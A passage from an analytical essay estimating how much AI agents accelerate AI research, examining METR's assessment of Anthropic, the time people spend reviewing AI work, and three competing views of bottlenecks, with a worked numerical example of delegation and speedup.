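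Doubling progress through labour alone then requires labour to become 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 doesn't necessarily conflict with either number, because it covers an earlier period and only AI's help with code.

METR's assessment doesn't measure how long people spend checking AI's work, but a large enough productivity gain would limit how long that could be. If labour is four times as productive, people spend a quarter as much time on each unit of research, so any work that still takes as long per unit as before can't have been more than a quarter of the original total. At Chen and Stratton's firms, review made up about 34% of coding and review labour before agents arrived. If review still took as long per unit of work, the speedup of coding and review together would stay below about 2.9.

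So if Cotra is right and Anthropic's split was similar, Anthropic's researchers must now spend less time checking each unit of work. They could have done this by using better tests, having agents review code, or accepting more risk, but the published evidence doesn't show which. The inference also doesn't hold at the low end of METR's range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula gives a labour gain of 1.6, and review could be as slow as before.

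METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see whether METR considered the time people spend on review, or why it didn't expect this to hold progress back. A faster overall pace also provides no information about the scaling exponent.

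### A lasting bottleneck, an escape or slow organisations

People who agree on most of these measurements still expect very different gains. Liang expects human effort to remain proportional to task size wherever people have to supply judgement. Greenblatt's experiments suggest that agents can already avoid this limit when a program can check the result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

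| View | What limits the gain | What happens to human effort as agents improve |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting human bottleneck | Decisions that the agent can't infer | The effort ratio falls, but effort stays proportional to task size |
| Escape on machine-checkable tasks | Whether a program can judge the result | Effort becomes almost constant where good checks exist and changes more slowly elsewhere |
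| Pace set by organisations | How quickly people change the way they work | Effort falls on delegated tasks, but much work stays as it was |

These views conflict less than they seem to, because each could be right about a different part of the work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a widening gap between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Liang's human bottleneck applies only while people have to make the novel decisions. If AI supplies the new ideas, progress could be very fast. An AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of step-by-step reasoning in less than four days.

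An example shows how the three limits combine. Suppose a program can check 30% of a firm's work, with an effort ratio of 0.01, and the other 70% needs human judgement, with a ratio of 0.3. If the firm gives all its work to agents, it needs 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.3, or about 21%, of the human time it needed before.

| Situation | Human time, relative to no AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| All work delegated | 21% | 4.7 |
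| Machine-checkable part takes no human time | 21% | 4.8 |
| Effort ratio for judgement halves to 0.15 | 11% | 9.3 |
| Machine-checkable share doubles to 60% | 13% | 7.9 |
| Firm delegates only half of each kind of work | 61% | 1.6 |

Even if the checkable part needed no human effort, the gain would be almost nothing, because people already spend so little time there. Gains depend much more on whether agents need less guidance on the other 70%, and on how much of it people can turn into work that a program can check. Better agents matter least for the firm that delegates only half its work. Perfect agents would raise its speedup from 1.6 to 2, while delegating everything to its current agents would raise it to 4.7.
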